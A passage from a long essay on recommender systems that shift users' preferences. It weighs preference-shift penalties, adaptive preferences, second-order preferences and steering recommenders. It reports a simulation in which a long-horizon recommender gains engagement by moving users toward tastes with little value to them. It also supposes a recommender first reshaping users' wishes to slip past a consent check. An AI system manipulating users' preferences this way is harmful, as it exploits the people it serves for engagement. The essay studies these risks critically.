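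Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if preferences are *stable*, which here means unlikely to change for the worse as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already face influences from many directions. The opinion shifts in the X experiment give some reason to doubt this. Nothing showed that the system gained from them, so they may have been side effects. Farquhar and colleagues also say that preferences could be unstable if the posts that most interest someone with a certain worldview are the ones that radicalize them.

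The score is also hard to calculate. Experiments cannot measure it beyond a single step, because the same person would have to see one set of posts while developing the preferences that another set would have produced. Designers therefore need to simulate the user, and the score depends on the assumptions in the simulation.

### Penalizing the shift itself

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) try to measure how much a recommender would shift its users' preferences and to penalize it for doing so. Their method also covers shifts that happen as a side effect.

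Carroll and colleagues first infer users' preferences from logs of the lists the system showed and the item the user picked from each. The researchers assume a formula linking preferences to picks, in which people are more likely to choose items that suit them better, with some randomness. A neural network takes a user's history and assigns probabilities to the preferences they might currently have. Training adjusts the network until its estimates, put through the formula, predict the user's next pick well.

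The network can then forecast the effect of a recommender that nobody has used yet. The new recommender produces a list, the network simulates the user's choice from it, and the program adds both to the history and repeats. Averaging many runs gives an estimate of how users' preferences would change.

Finally, they compare the result with two sets of preferences they consider relatively safe. One is the user's initial preferences. The other is the preferences the user would have developed under random recommendations, which they call *natural preference shifts*. The penalty is the difference between how well the chosen items suit the user's current preferences and how well they suit the safe ones. With the weights that Carroll and colleagues use, engagement minus the penalties comes to the same thing as maximizing

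V(current) + V(initial) + V(random)

where each V is the total value of the same chosen items by a different set of preferences.

The method relies heavily on the assumed formula for choices, which stipulates how erratically people choose. Armstrong and a co-author proved that this kind of assumption is necessary. In the simulation, a moderately wrong formula distorted the estimates little, but a worse one distorted them more. A wrong formula also predicted choices less well, which would give a company some warning.

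### What the simulation found

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because nobody can check an estimate of a real person's preferences against the truth. Each user's taste is a direction on a circle, and an item is worth 1 to a user if it points the same way as their taste and −1 if it points the opposite way. Users start with tastes around 130° and gradually adopt ones that suit what they expect the feed to offer.

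The researchers designed this environment so that manipulating users would increase engagement. Users choose less randomly when their tastes are near 80° or 270°, which makes them easier to engage, and the effect is much stronger at 270°. A recommender that plans ahead therefore gets more engagement by moving users to 270°, although they start much closer to 80°.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences (engagement) | Value by initial preferences | Value by random-feed preferences |
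|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, long-horizon ranking got the most engagement by showing people items that had almost no net value under their original preferences. With the penalty, the items suited people's original preferences even better than their current ones. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it is about 30%, and it leaves the penalized system with less engagement than even the unpenalized myopic one.

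These figures come from recommenders that had access to the exact rules by which the simulated users changed. A real platform would have to use the learned network instead. The penalized long-horizon system did nearly as well when trained on the network, with true scores of 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43. But the network overestimated how well the unpenalized system trained on it did by random-feed preferences, giving a score of 1.48 when the true score was −1.83. The network still ranked the systems correctly, so a company might use it to compare recommenders, but a good score wouldn't prove that a recommender is harmless.

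The network also had helpful training data of a kind that is rare in ordinary logs. Half of its records came from a recommender that offered an even mix of all content 80% of the time, which is very close to the random feed the network later had to simulate.

The penalty reduces the incentive to shift preferences but does not eliminate it. If a shift adds 5 points under the new preferences and subtracts 2 under each of the other two sets, the total still rises by 1. The penalty can also miss a loss of interest, because it depends only on the value of the items that people choose. Suppose an all-cooking feed leaves a man's enjoyment of cooking videos unchanged but ends his interest in football. The cooking videos are worth the same under his old and new preferences, so there is no penalty.

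### A random feed is still a feed

Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare users with people who could take in all the available content and fully control how their tastes developed. They use random recommendations as an approximation, because these at least remove the recommender's control over what users see. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, like the idea of penalizing the wrong kinds of preference shift but object that defining natural shifts by random recommendations is merely pragmatic.

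Random recommendations influence people too, and in the simulation they moved users toward 80°. On a real platform, their effect would depend on the catalogue. If 60% of the videos are gossip, a random feed is 60% gossip, and under this method the taste that feed produces would count as natural. The company could change the baseline just by acquiring different videos.

Other baselines are possible, and they can give very different results. Suppose that after a year, the gossip viewer would want 40% of her videos to be gossip with the ranked feed, 35% with a chronological feed, 25% with a random feed, and 5% without the app. The ranked feed has then shifted her preference by 5, 15 or 35 percentage points, depending on the baseline. Each figure could be correct. The first measures the effect of ranking posts compared with showing them in chronological order, and the last measures the effect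 of joining the app at all.

Carroll and colleagues (2024) also define influence by comparison with a system that does nothing. They acknowledge that it can be hard to say what doing nothing means in practice, but reply that the comparison is still useful for analyzing incentives, and that designers should be more cautious about influence where the comparison is especially hard to apply. This is a good defense of the concept in theory, but an engineer still wouldn't know which feed to simulate.

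*Constructive Alignment* lets the baseline vary with the setting, so an educational system might be compared with a human tutor. That is sensible, but choosing a tutor means deciding that a tutor's influence is acceptable, and the baseline was attractive partly because it seemed to avoid such decisions.

### Users who have already changed

Someone who has used feeds for ten years has no untouched preferences to measure, a problem Carroll and colleagues recognized in 2022. A forecast that starts from today's preferences includes the effects of past recommendations in its baseline, even if those recommendations have already pushed people to extremes.

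The method uses one network to estimate a user's preferences at the start of the records from their later choices. A second network then simulates how those preferences would have developed if the user had had a different recommender from the beginning. In tests, these reconstructions were generally less accurate than the method's other estimates. They also go back only as far as the platform's own records. That may be enough to measure one platform's effect, but if each platform starts from tastes that other platforms have already shaped, none of them has to account for their combined effect.

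A company could instead give some new users a random feed for a year and observe them directly. But many would probably leave, and those who stayed would not be typical.

### Harmful change and welcome change

People can also change for the worse without a recommender. Suppose a man is becoming a compulsive gambler, and a feed that showed him other things would help him lose interest. The more the feed helps, the further his preferences move from the baseline of what he would have wanted without it, and a system scored partly by those baseline preferences is rewarded for showing him gambling videos. *Constructive Alignment* concedes that comparison with no intervention is inadequate when someone's preferences are already becoming harmful, as in addiction.

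The opposite problem is that a penalty discourages changes people are glad of. Suppose a feed could introduce a woman to opera. Each opera video would be worth 0.9 by the tastes she would develop, −0.2 by her initial tastes and −0.1 by those she would have had with a random feed, for a total of 0.6. Pop videos would not change her tastes and would score 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, for a total of 1.4, so the system would keep showing her pop. It would choose opera only if the tastes she would develop counted more than three times as much as each of the others. But with those weights, it would also choose conspiracy videos with the same three values as opera. Ashton and Franklin argue that a system can tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones only by learning what users want their preferences to be.

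Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe shifts is incomplete, so the penalty will count against some harmless recommenders. They call initial preferences a very crude standard and do not want a system that keeps people's tastes fixed. They combine several standards to hedge against the faults of each, and argue that current systems make a worse assumption by treating all preference shifts as harmless. They also suggest that a large departure from the safe shifts should prompt an investigation. There is a strong case for using the comparison to decide when to investigate, but it is harder to defend as part of a target, because the system will avoid teaching the woman to like opera before anyone can investigate.

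*Constructive Alignment* allows more change. It would cap both the gap between a user's preferences and the baseline at any moment and the sum of those gaps over time. But a lasting change adds to the sum at every step. If the woman's new taste puts her 2 points from the baseline each week and the sum is capped at 100, she reaches the cap in 50 weeks, however much she enjoys opera. The measure also compares average preferences, so it could show no shift when a system is equally likely to push someone to either of two opposite extremes.

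### From simulated users to real ones

A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no attempt to apply these penalties to data from real users. *Constructive Alignment* is purely theoretical and leaves open how to measure preferences, which baseline to use and where to set the limits. Lankireddy and colleagues mention a 2023 study in which Wang and others used data to learn what causes preferences to change, but that study mainly concerned causes outside the recommender.

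Before basing a penalty on the forecasts, a platform could test them by randomly assigning some new users to a feed with a large share of random recommendations and training the network only on everyone else. After a few months, it would show both groups the same lists and check whether the network had predicted how their choices would differ. If the predictions were wrong, the platform would not yet know how its users would have behaved on a different feed, let alone what they would have wanted. Even accurate predictions would not prove that the network had found users' true preferences, since different preferences can produce the same choices.

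## When users are satisfied because they have adjusted to the feed

A platform that can't tell what its users would have wanted on another feed can still ask whether they are satisfied with their current one. Suppose a woman spends January looking for news about her town on a video app and finds almost none. By June she has stopped looking, gives the feed four out of five, and says local news is dull anyway. She means it, but her answer is poor evidence that the app was right to leave local news out.

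Her preference may be an *adaptive preference*, one that a person forms by adjusting their wants to the options they have. Philosophers and development economists have argued for decades about what such preferences show, mostly when discussing people much poorer than the users of video apps.

### The fox and the grapes

In a fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the story to argue against judging policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. By that standard, the fox loses nothing by being denied the grapes, since he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them because he was convinced he would never get them, so his indifference can't justify keeping them from him.

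Elster calls a preference adaptive when it changes because an option is out of reach and the change happens without the person's awareness, easing the frustration of wanting something unobtainable. People usually adapt by thinking less of what they can't have. They also tend to adapt more than necessary. The fox in Aesop's fable, for example, could have stopped wanting the grapes without despising them.

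The fable leaves open whether the fox's beliefs or his preferences have changed. If he now thinks that ripe grapes are unripe, he has acquired a false belief. His preferences have changed in the strict sense only if his palate has changed, so that those grapes are too sour for him.

People can also want something more because they can't have it, as with forbidden fruit. Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, calls such preferences counter-adaptive. A gap in a feed therefore doesn't prove that users have adapted to the gap.

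Elster contrasts the fox with people whose wants change in other ways, such as through learning. Someone who has lived in both the city and the country and now prefers the country has experience to go on, and the change is likely to last, whereas the fox might well want grapes again if somebody lowered the vine. But a preference can also last because of habit. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, discusses a farmer who works in the city and then returns to the countryside. The farmer may know what suits him, or he may be unable to do without what he is used to.

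Elster also separates the fox from people who plan their own characters, such as a Stoic or a Buddhist who sets out to want less. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three accounts of this difference in Elster and rejects them all. For example, the difference can't simply be that the fox changes unconsciously, because people become hungry and sleepy without deciding to, and nobody thinks that makes them less free. Colburn argues instead that the influence on the fox is *covert*, meaning that the fox cannot be aware of what explains it, whereas the Stoic knows why he wants less.

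Manipulation also differs from adaptation, because it requires someone who sets out to shape another person's wants. The fox in the fable came to dislike grapes without anyone arranging it. Users can likewise adapt to a feed even if the system gains nothing from their doing so.

### Can a satisfied person be badly off?

The economist Amartya Sen observed that a person who is hungry, ill and homeless may still report being happy after learning "to take pleasure in small mercies". *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, a LibreTexts chapter by the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, gives this as one of Sen's reasons for refusing to measure welfare by happiness or satisfied desires. He instead developed an approach based on *capabilities*, meaning what people are really able to do and be.

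In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, Nussbaum describes talking to severely malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government program arrived, they apparently felt no anger about this and didn't think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they protested to the local government and asked for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. They were much less content, so a satisfaction survey would have counted the program as a failure, but they were also cleaner, protected their food from flies, and would not have gone back.

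Nussbaum concludes that existing preferences are a bad basis for a country's fundamental political principles and a poor measure of its quality of life. She starts instead from a list of central capabilities that governments should secure for everyone. But she rejects the view that people's wants are irrelevant, because that view ignores what people have learned from experience. She also wants governments to give people the ability to live in certain ways without making them live that way.

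The philosopher Serene Khader thinks that many accounts of adaptive preferences wrongly treat oppressed people as unable to choose for themselves. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she describes them as making reasonable choices among bad options. She thinks the problem with an adaptive preference is its effect on the person's life, not a loss of autonomy. She defines a preference as adaptive if it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and we don't think she would have formed it in better conditions. The preference of the fox in Elster's example probably doesn't meet this definition, since a fox can flourish without grapes.

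The philosopher Donald Bruckner defends many adaptive preferences as rational and worth pursuing. People routinely fit their ambitions to their circumstances, and someone who gives up an impossible career and commits to a possible one may be acting sensibly. Bruckner distinguishes good adaptive preferences from bad ones by whether the person endorses them on reflection, so a preference she endorses can be worth satisfying even if she would have wanted something else with more options.

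These writers disagree about whether anything other than a person's own considered judgment can show that a sincere preference is a poor guide to her good. Elster thinks the way the preference formed can show this, Nussbaum and Khader think its effect on her life can, and Bruckner leaves the judgment to her. So if a woman reflects on her narrow feed and still endorses it, Bruckner would not object, but the others might.

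One can also accept Sen's examples without giving up on preferences. *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017) argues that the usual criticism rests on a questionable idea of what a preference is, and that it is easy to see why poor women are badly off even if welfare consists in satisfied preferences. A person can be content with what she has and still prefer something else. If that is right, the villagers' contentment did not show that they preferred dirty water to clean. Similarly, a feed survey that asks only "How satisfied are you?" does not show whether users would prefer a different feed.

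It is uncertain how common adaptation is. According to LibreTexts, Tania Burchardt analysed a group of British people born in 1970 and found that past deprivation greatly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who could have stayed in full-time education chose to do so. But David Clark reviewed research on development and found only limited support for the claim that poor people adapt in this way.

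### Four out of five

A limited search found no work that applies this debate directly to recommender systems. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites Nussbaum on the subject but discusses AI in general. Khosrowi and Beck come closer when they ask whether recommenders have genuine information about the preferences that matter for welfare. There is an obvious reason to doubt that they do when a user has formed a preference by giving up on everything else.

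Suppose a company ranks videos by predicted survey answers, and the average survey score rises from 3.4 in January to 4.0 in December. Users may have adjusted to the feed in any of three ways, which have very different implications for their welfare.

They may have *lowered their expectations*. Suppose a user's satisfaction depends on how much she enjoys a video and on whether it beats what she expected:

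satisfaction = enjoyment + ½ × (enjoyment − expected enjoyment)

If a user's enjoyment of the videos stays at 3.6 all year but her expectations fall from 4.0 in January to 2.8 in December, her satisfaction rises from 3.4 to 4.0. She is better off in that she is no longer disappointed, but the videos have not improved.

They may have *recalibrated the rating scale*. Nothing fixes what a five means, so a user might give it to the best video she has seen lately, give a one to the worst, and space the others evenly between:

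rating = 1 + 4 × (enjoyment − worst) ÷ (best − worst)

Suppose she enjoys a typical clip at 65 on an inner scale of 100. In January the worst clip she remembers was a 20 and the best a 95, so she rates the typical clip 3.4. Over the year the app stops showing her the best clips, and by December the best one she remembers is an 80. This decline in the feed raises her rating of the typical clip to 4.0, although she enjoys it exactly as much as before.

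Or their *tastes may have narrowed* to what the app offers. In this example, the feed is half cooking and half comedy all year, and each rating is what the average user would give a video of that kind after watching it.

| Kind of video | Share of the feed | Rating in January | Rating in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 50% | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| Comedy | 50% | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Music | 0% | 4.4 | 3.0 |
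| History | 0% | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Local news | 0% | 4.2 | 2.7 |

The survey covers only videos that people saw, so it again records a rise from 3.4 to 4.0. In January the average user would have rated four of the five kinds of video at least 3.5, but by December only two. A feed split between music and local news would have scored 4.3 in January, higher than any score the company achieved. If the company tries that feed in December, the feed will score 2.85, and the company will conclude that its original choice was right.

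Only narrowed tastes change how users rank the videos, so only they are a preference shift. Elster thought adaptation typically involved the sort of change seen here, where users rank music, history and local news lower than before. The survey misses this change because it has no questions about videos missing from users' feeds.

A ranking alone wouldn't show what had happened either, because a user who moves cooking above local news may have come to like cooking more or the news less. Mongin raises this difficulty for Elster, who wants to distinguish devaluing what one can't have from coming to value what one can have more highly. Ordinary utility theory has no zero point from which to tell these apart. The apparent zero point on a five-point scale doesn't solve the problem, because it moves when users recalibrate the scale.

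### Hard cases

The woman who gave up on local news resembles the fox, but she may not have adjusted her preferences as he did. She may get her news from the radio and rate the app as entertainment, in which case her rating of four is a fair answer to the question. Khader warns against mistaking an outside constraint for a fact about someone's psychology, and against overlooking trade-offs that people make for good reasons. Both mistakes are easy to make here, since the logs show only that she stopped searching.

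If she has talked herself out of caring, Elster would discount her new preference. Khader would first ask what she has lost, which may be very little, or a good deal if her town floods and she misses the warnings. Bruckner would want to know what she thinks of the change. The company can start offering her some local news again before it settles this question, since she can skip it in a few seconds if she doesn't want it. Overruling her and filling her feed with council meetings would need a much stronger justification.

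Suppose a man joins an app that has only cooking videos and comes to love them. He never wanted anything else from it, so he had nothing to renounce. He cooks well and looks forward to his evenings. Most people like the food they grew up with for similar reasons, and it would be odd to call that a defect. He likes the videos for what is good about them, not because he believes everything else is out of reach, so his preference doesn't fit Elster's account. It doesn't threaten his flourishing either, so it would be wrong to discount it.

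Even so, he might have given a high rating to whatever he got, like the people who spent a year on feed A or feed B. His five out of five therefore doesn't show that the company was right to offer only cooking. A preference can be a good guide to what to show someone tonight without being any use for judging the policy that produced it.

In the last case, average satisfaction rises because the mix of users changes, even though no one has adjusted. Suppose an app has 1,000 users, of whom 600 rate it 4 and 400 rate it 2.5, for an average of 3.4. If the 400 leave, the average rises to 4.0. This is *survivorship*. The survey reaches only the users who stayed, and those who didn't adapt are the most likely to leave. The app's score would have risen more reliably if the woman who wanted local news had deleted it in March than if she had learned to like it.

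The average can rise even if no one leaves, because a survey that samples viewing sessions, as Meta's does on Reels, asks heavy viewers more often than light ones. If the 400 stayed but watched a quarter as much as before, while the others watched the same amount, the average answer would rise to about 3.8. To avoid this, a company can choose a group of users in January, give each person equal weight, and keep asking all of them, including those who quit. People who have deleted an app are hard to reach and have little reason to answer, but the company can at least report how many it lost.

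### Testing for adaptation

The most natural test is to show users a wider range of options before asking what they want. The company could add music, history and local news to the feed for a month, then ask them to rate everything and choose a mix. If the woman likes the local news at once, she had probably given up on finding it or never knew the app could provide it.

If she rates it 2.7, the test can't show whether she lost the taste during the year or never had it. A month may also be too short for an interest that takes time to grow, such as opera, and the month itself influences what she wants.

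A fall in satisfaction with the old feed also doesn't prove that the earlier satisfaction was adaptive. Mongin discusses Elster's example of the Industrial Revolution, in which people come to think less of industrial society once they can imagine a fairer version of it. Better videos could also make the cooking clips look worse. The villagers' malnutrition gave Nussbaum separate evidence that they had been badly off, whatever they thought about it, but very little evidence about a video feed is as clear.

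Elster tentatively suggests a stricter test, in which a change in what is available should not reverse someone's preference between two other things. If the app removes local news and a man who used to prefer history to comedy now prefers comedy, his new preference fails the test. But Elster also treats it as a sign of autonomy when people rank something unavailable above anything they can have, since they evidently haven't adapted to its absence. Mongin points out that these criteria conflict in the Industrial Revolution example. People there rank the fairer society first, which suggests autonomy, but they also reverse their preference between the old society and the new one, which suggests a lack of it. The stricter test would also fail to detect the woman's adaptation if she lost interest in local news but ranked everything else as before.

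Mongin also doubts that people can evaluate things they have no chance of having. A platform has an easier task than a historian, because it can show someone a history video and ask what she thinks of it, but it can't show her what it would be like to have followed history for five years.

Colburn's idea of covert influence suggests telling people how their preferences formed. The app might tell the woman that it has shown her almost no local news since January, and ask whether she still finds it dull. A fox who learned why he had turned against the grapes would presumably waver. But the woman might say yes to please whoever asked, and if her taste has really narrowed, she could easily still find local news dull after learning why.

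Burchardt's method compares groups, so researchers don't have to ask users about their motives. Some towns have dozens of people making videos about them and others have none. If users in the poorly served towns say they care less about local news, and the towns are otherwise alike, the supply of videos has probably shaped what users want. The comparison wouldn't show whether users in those towns had given up on local news or users elsewhere had discovered an interest in it, and it would miss any adaptation that all users share.

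To detect recalibration, the company could have people rate the same few reference clips in January and in December. If ratings of those clips rise as much as ratings of the feed, people are probably using the scale differently. But people may tire of a clip they have seen before or grow fond of it, and lower expectations can raise its rating too. The company could instead ask users to choose between clips, which avoids the rating scale, but those choices wouldn't show whether users enjoy anything on the app as much as they once did.

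## Asking people how they want their preferences to change

Bruckner would want to know whether the woman who gave up on local news is relieved that she no longer cares or wishes she still did. Either answer would express a *second-order preference*, a preference about one's own preferences. Some researchers think recommenders should use such answers to decide which changes in taste to encourage.

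### Wanting to want

Harry Frankfurt popularized the idea that people have desires about their own desires in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Sider lists Frankfurt's terms in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as watch a clip, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a first-order desire. A person's *will* is the desire that moves them to act. A *second-order volition* is a person's wish for a particular desire to be their will.

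A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a psychotherapist who wants to feel an addict's craving, to understand patients better, but does not want to take the drug. The gossip viewer may likewise be content with her taste for gossip and object only to watching it at eleven at night. If so, the app could stop showing her gossip at that hour without trying to change her taste.

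Frankfurt also compares two addicts, each of whom wants both to take the drug and to abstain. The unwilling addict wants his desire to abstain to win. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a *wanton*, doesn't care which desire wins. Both may take the drug equally often, so we could not tell them apart by their behavior. A company that ranks only by clicks treats all its users as if they didn't care which of their desires wins.

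### Three questions for a user

Ashton and Franklin, who call second-order preferences "meta-preferences", describe three things that a recommender could ask about. It could ask whether a user likes having a taste she already has, which gives four combinations:

| | She likes the videos | She dislikes the videos |
|---|---|---|
| She is glad of this | *Righteous pleasure*: she enjoys cooking videos and approves of that | *Righteous hatred*: she can't stand cruel pranks and is glad she can't |
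| She wishes it were otherwise | *Guilty pleasure*: she enjoys gossip and wishes she didn't | *Guilty hatred*: she finds exercise videos tedious and wishes she enjoyed them |

It could also ask what she wants to like in future, which Ashton and Franklin call a *conative preference*. One of the two dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so as not to miss out on dishes that contain them. Guilt about a taste doesn't show whether she wants to change it, because someone can be embarrassed about liking gossip and still not want to stop.

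Finally, it could ask about her *preference-change preferences*, meaning which ways of being changed she accepts. People generally welcome changes they bring about themselves through learning, and object to manipulation. Franklin and colleagues discuss friction, which means making something slow or needlessly complicated so that people do it less. The gossip viewer might accept science clips at the top of her feed but object if the app made gossip clips load slowly, even if both would change her tastes the way she wants.

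### Welcome and unwelcome shifts

Suppose the same feed makes two people equally keen on science. One had hoped for this, while the other is a novelist who wanted to spend her evenings on fiction and resents the change. Both shifts have the same cause, the same size, and the same difference from what each person would have wanted without the feed. A penalty on unnatural shifts, like the one Carroll and colleagues propose, would therefore treat them alike. Ashton and Franklin conclude that causal analysis is not enough, and that only second-order preferences can separate welcome shifts from unwelcome ones. They add that a system can do harm by preventing a change that someone wants.

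The word "only" goes too far. Serene Khader would look at what the change does to the person's life, and others might ask whether the person is glad of it afterwards. But Ashton and Franklin are right that measuring how far a taste moved, and why, can't show whether the change was welcome. Asking users also means a company doesn't have to decide for itself which tastes are good.

Asking could also help distinguish Bob from Diana, whose preferences had the same numbers. Before seeing any conspiracy videos, Bob would presumably say he did not want to become a conspiracy theorist. Diana, tired on her couch, may well wish she felt like working out. The system would have to ask Bob early, because once converted he would probably be happy with his new taste. The would-be poet is a harder case, since he would probably consent in advance to a life he would come to dislike.

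### Asking for consent

Ashton and Franklin propose that if a recommender could predict how an item would change a user's preferences, it should ask whether she is comfortable with that change before showing her the item. They compare this to film classification, although that warns viewers about a film's content rather than its effect on them. They also suggest telling users what the system has inferred about them. If a user disagrees that she likes 1970s musicals, for example, the system can treat her viewing of them as an anomaly.

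The proposal requires forecasts of how people's tastes will change, and researchers have mostly tested such forecasts on simulated users. It also works poorly when tastes change gradually. No single video changed the cooking viewer's taste noticeably, so she would have had no reason to heed a warning about any one of them, and constant warnings would have been too disruptive. A company could instead ask a user how she wants her tastes to change, such as whether she would like to become more interested in science over the next few months, and let her change her mind at any time.

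### Putting the wish into the score

Suppose the gossip viewer says she wants to enjoy science as much as cooking, and gossip somewhat less than she does now. The system could then rank videos by

score = enjoyment now + k × progress

Enjoyment is on a scale of 0 to 10. Progress is the system's estimate of how much closer the video will bring her tastes to the ones she wants, in points on the same scale. The number k is how many points of enjoyment tonight she would give up for one point of progress. With k = 30, the scores might be:

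| Video | Enjoyment now | Progress | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-minute science clip | 4 | 0.10 | 7.0 |
| Gossip clip | 7 | −0.05 | 5.5 |
| Cooking clip | 5 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Hour-long physics lecture | 2 | −0.05 | 0.5 |

If the system ranked the videos by enjoyment alone, gossip would come first and the science clip third. Taking her wish into account moves the science clip to the top, although she doesn't yet enjoy it much. The lecture stays at the bottom because the system predicts that it would bore her and put her off science. A flat bonus of 3 points for anything about science would have raised the lecture to the level of the cooking clip. Once her tastes reach her goal, no video can bring them closer, so her wish no longer raises science in the ranking.

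The result depends on how people's tastes change. If mere exposure is the main influence, even a dull lecture might make her fonder of science, so its progress should be positive. The result also depends on k, because the science clip beats gossip only if k is above 20, and she may not know her own k. Franklin and colleagues caution that a weak second-order preference should not automatically override a strong first-order one. If k is too high, one casual remark about science could lead the system to keep showing her videos she doesn't enjoy.

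This score still gives the system an incentive to shift her preferences, but in a direction she has chosen.

### A simulation of user-directed change

*What do you want to want?* (2022), a Radboud University thesis, examines a similar idea using simulated users. The users could give corrective feedback to bring recommendations closer to the tastes they wanted to develop. The recommender, which matched people to items by the items' features, combined this feedback with its predictions of what each user liked. The thesis measured how much users' tastes changed and how well those changes matched their goals.

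The mechanism produced changes that users wanted, but the recommendations became less accurate, and both the recommendations and the users' tastes became much more homogeneous. Some loss of accuracy is natural, since a system that caters to the person someone wants to become will be worse at predicting what they would choose today. The homogeneity is more worrying, and it could be worse on a real platform if people's ideals are more alike than their tastes. For example, many people may wish they liked exercise, while hardly anyone wishes they liked gossip. The thesis does not treat the mechanism as a complete solution, because it considers only individual satisfaction.

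The simulation used a tool called T-RECS. To simulate changing tastes, T-RECS shifts the user's preferences after each choice according to a rule, which researchers can write themselves (*T-RECS*, 2021). The result therefore shows that feedback can steer users whose tastes follow such a rule, but it doesn't show that real people's tastes follow one.

### Steering toward someone else's goal

Other researchers have built recommenders that deliberately lead people toward a chosen taste, but the user usually doesn't choose it. *Influential Recommender System* (Zhu, Ge and colleagues, 2022) describes a way for businesses to interest people in items they did not originally care about. In its example, Eric has watched *Inception* and *The Matrix*, and the system tries to get him to watch *The Notebook*, a romance. It first recommends *The Abyss*, *The Terminator* and *Avatar*, which another fan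 of *The Matrix* watched. It then recommends *Titanic*, which has the same director as those three and is also a romance, and finally *The Notebook*. The system also estimates how impressionable each user is and steers more impressionable users more aggressively.

In tests on existing records, 25.9% of the sequences reached a randomly chosen target film within 20 recommendations, and 14.2% reached the target in a music dataset. Zhu and colleagues assume that users accept every recommendation, so a sequence succeeds if the system eventually recommends the target. The figures therefore don't measure how often people would be persuaded. To estimate whether users had become more interested in the target, they used another recommender model trained on the same kind of records. That model's top 20 guesses included the film a person watched next only about 26% of the time. It also learns which films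 tend to follow which, and those patterns may reflect existing tastes. For example, people who choose *Titanic* may already like romances.

Later systems use other methods. In *Leveraging LLMs for Influence Path Planning in Proactive Recommendation* (2024), a language model plans the sequence of recommendations, under instructions not to recommend the target directly. *Proactive Recommendation in Social Networks* (2024) describes steering a person by showing the target to their neighbors in the network. *ProRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to guide users while keeping their simulated click rates high. Agreeing to a change in one's preferences does not imply agreeing to every method of bringing it about. Someone who would happily let an app introduce her to romances might still object to its working through her friends.

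*Proactive Guiding Strategy for Item-side Fairness in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) notes that most earlier work doesn't make clear how to choose the targets. It chooses its own targets to treat items more fairly, and lists both escaping filter bubbles and effective ad placement as benefits of steering. Education is somewhat different, because students often share the goal. *Trajectory-Based Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) discusses such recommenders, which serve long-term objectives instead of immediate preferences. The same technique could also serve Eric if he picked *The Notebook* himself, perhaps because his girlfriend loves it.

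### Instructions in ordinary language

Several platforms now let users say what they want to see. On Threads, a user can write a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and asks for more or less of a topic, and the feed changes for three days, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). Hutchinson reports that Facebook users who mark a post as interesting or uninteresting may get follow-up questions about what they liked or disliked. Instagram's Your Algorithm tool shows users the topics it has inferred they like and lets them add or remove some.

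People can use these controls to request content, but not to ask the system to change what they like. "Show me more science" could come from a person who loves science or from one who wants to learn to love it. *SteerEval* (2026) includes aspirational and long-term goals among people's reasons for steering a recommender, so some users probably want to learn to like what they request. If both people skip the first five science clips, the system has probably picked the wrong ones for the science lover, while the learner may need easier clips or more time. Three days, though long enough to follow a basketball game, is probably too short for the learner to acquire a taste for science.

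Platforms decide which requests users can make. Bell (2026), in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, points out that Instagram's tool does not let people ask for more posts from accounts they follow. In a June 2026 post, which appears in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*, the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, wrote that recommendations had taken away some of people's agency and that giving them more control was in the company's business interest. He added that Instagram is working on letting users request people and moods as well as topics. Ammon News' *Social media’s next evolution* (2026) describes such controls as a way for companies to increase engagement. The company and the user both gain if she asks for something she would rather watch, but their interests conflict if she wants to want the app less.

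Researchers have built tools that give users more say over their feeds. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that lets people state the purpose of a feed, choose its sources and set how much relevance, recency and popularity count. In a study lasting several weeks, 15 users of the social network Bluesky managed to separate what they wanted to see from what they tended to engage with, but this took more effort than they were used to. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* found that people preferred feeds based on an interview about their wishes to feeds based on their own unaided descriptions.

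Another approach is to work out people's goals from their behavior and check the results with them. The software in *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (2026) does this with everyday computer use and looks for conflicts between long-term goals. For example, it suggested that one of its creators set aside 30 minutes before the next assignment to finish evaluating a safety service for their parents. The suggestion served that person's own goal, but behavior is a poor guide to tastes that someone wishes they had, because they may not have acted on them yet.

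### Who shapes the wishes

Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could get around their proposal by first changing a user's second-order preferences and then changing her tastes with her approval. For example, it could show the gossip viewer self-improvement videos until she wanted to like whatever the app had most of.

The company therefore faces the same dilemma as with first-order preferences. Using the wishes she recorded in January risks lock-in, while using her latest wishes rewards the system for encouraging easy goals, such as learning to like something she was about to like anyway.

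The wishes users express can also come from other people. Houghton (2026), in *Forget 'Subscribe'*, advises musicians to reach more listeners by teaching their fans to instruct their feeds. On Threads, people can repost someone else's request to apply it to their own feed. Taking a friend's suggestion is fine, but an instruction in a user's own words may still serve somebody else's goal. Frankfurt's critics raise a related worry about where a desire came from.

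### Which wish should win

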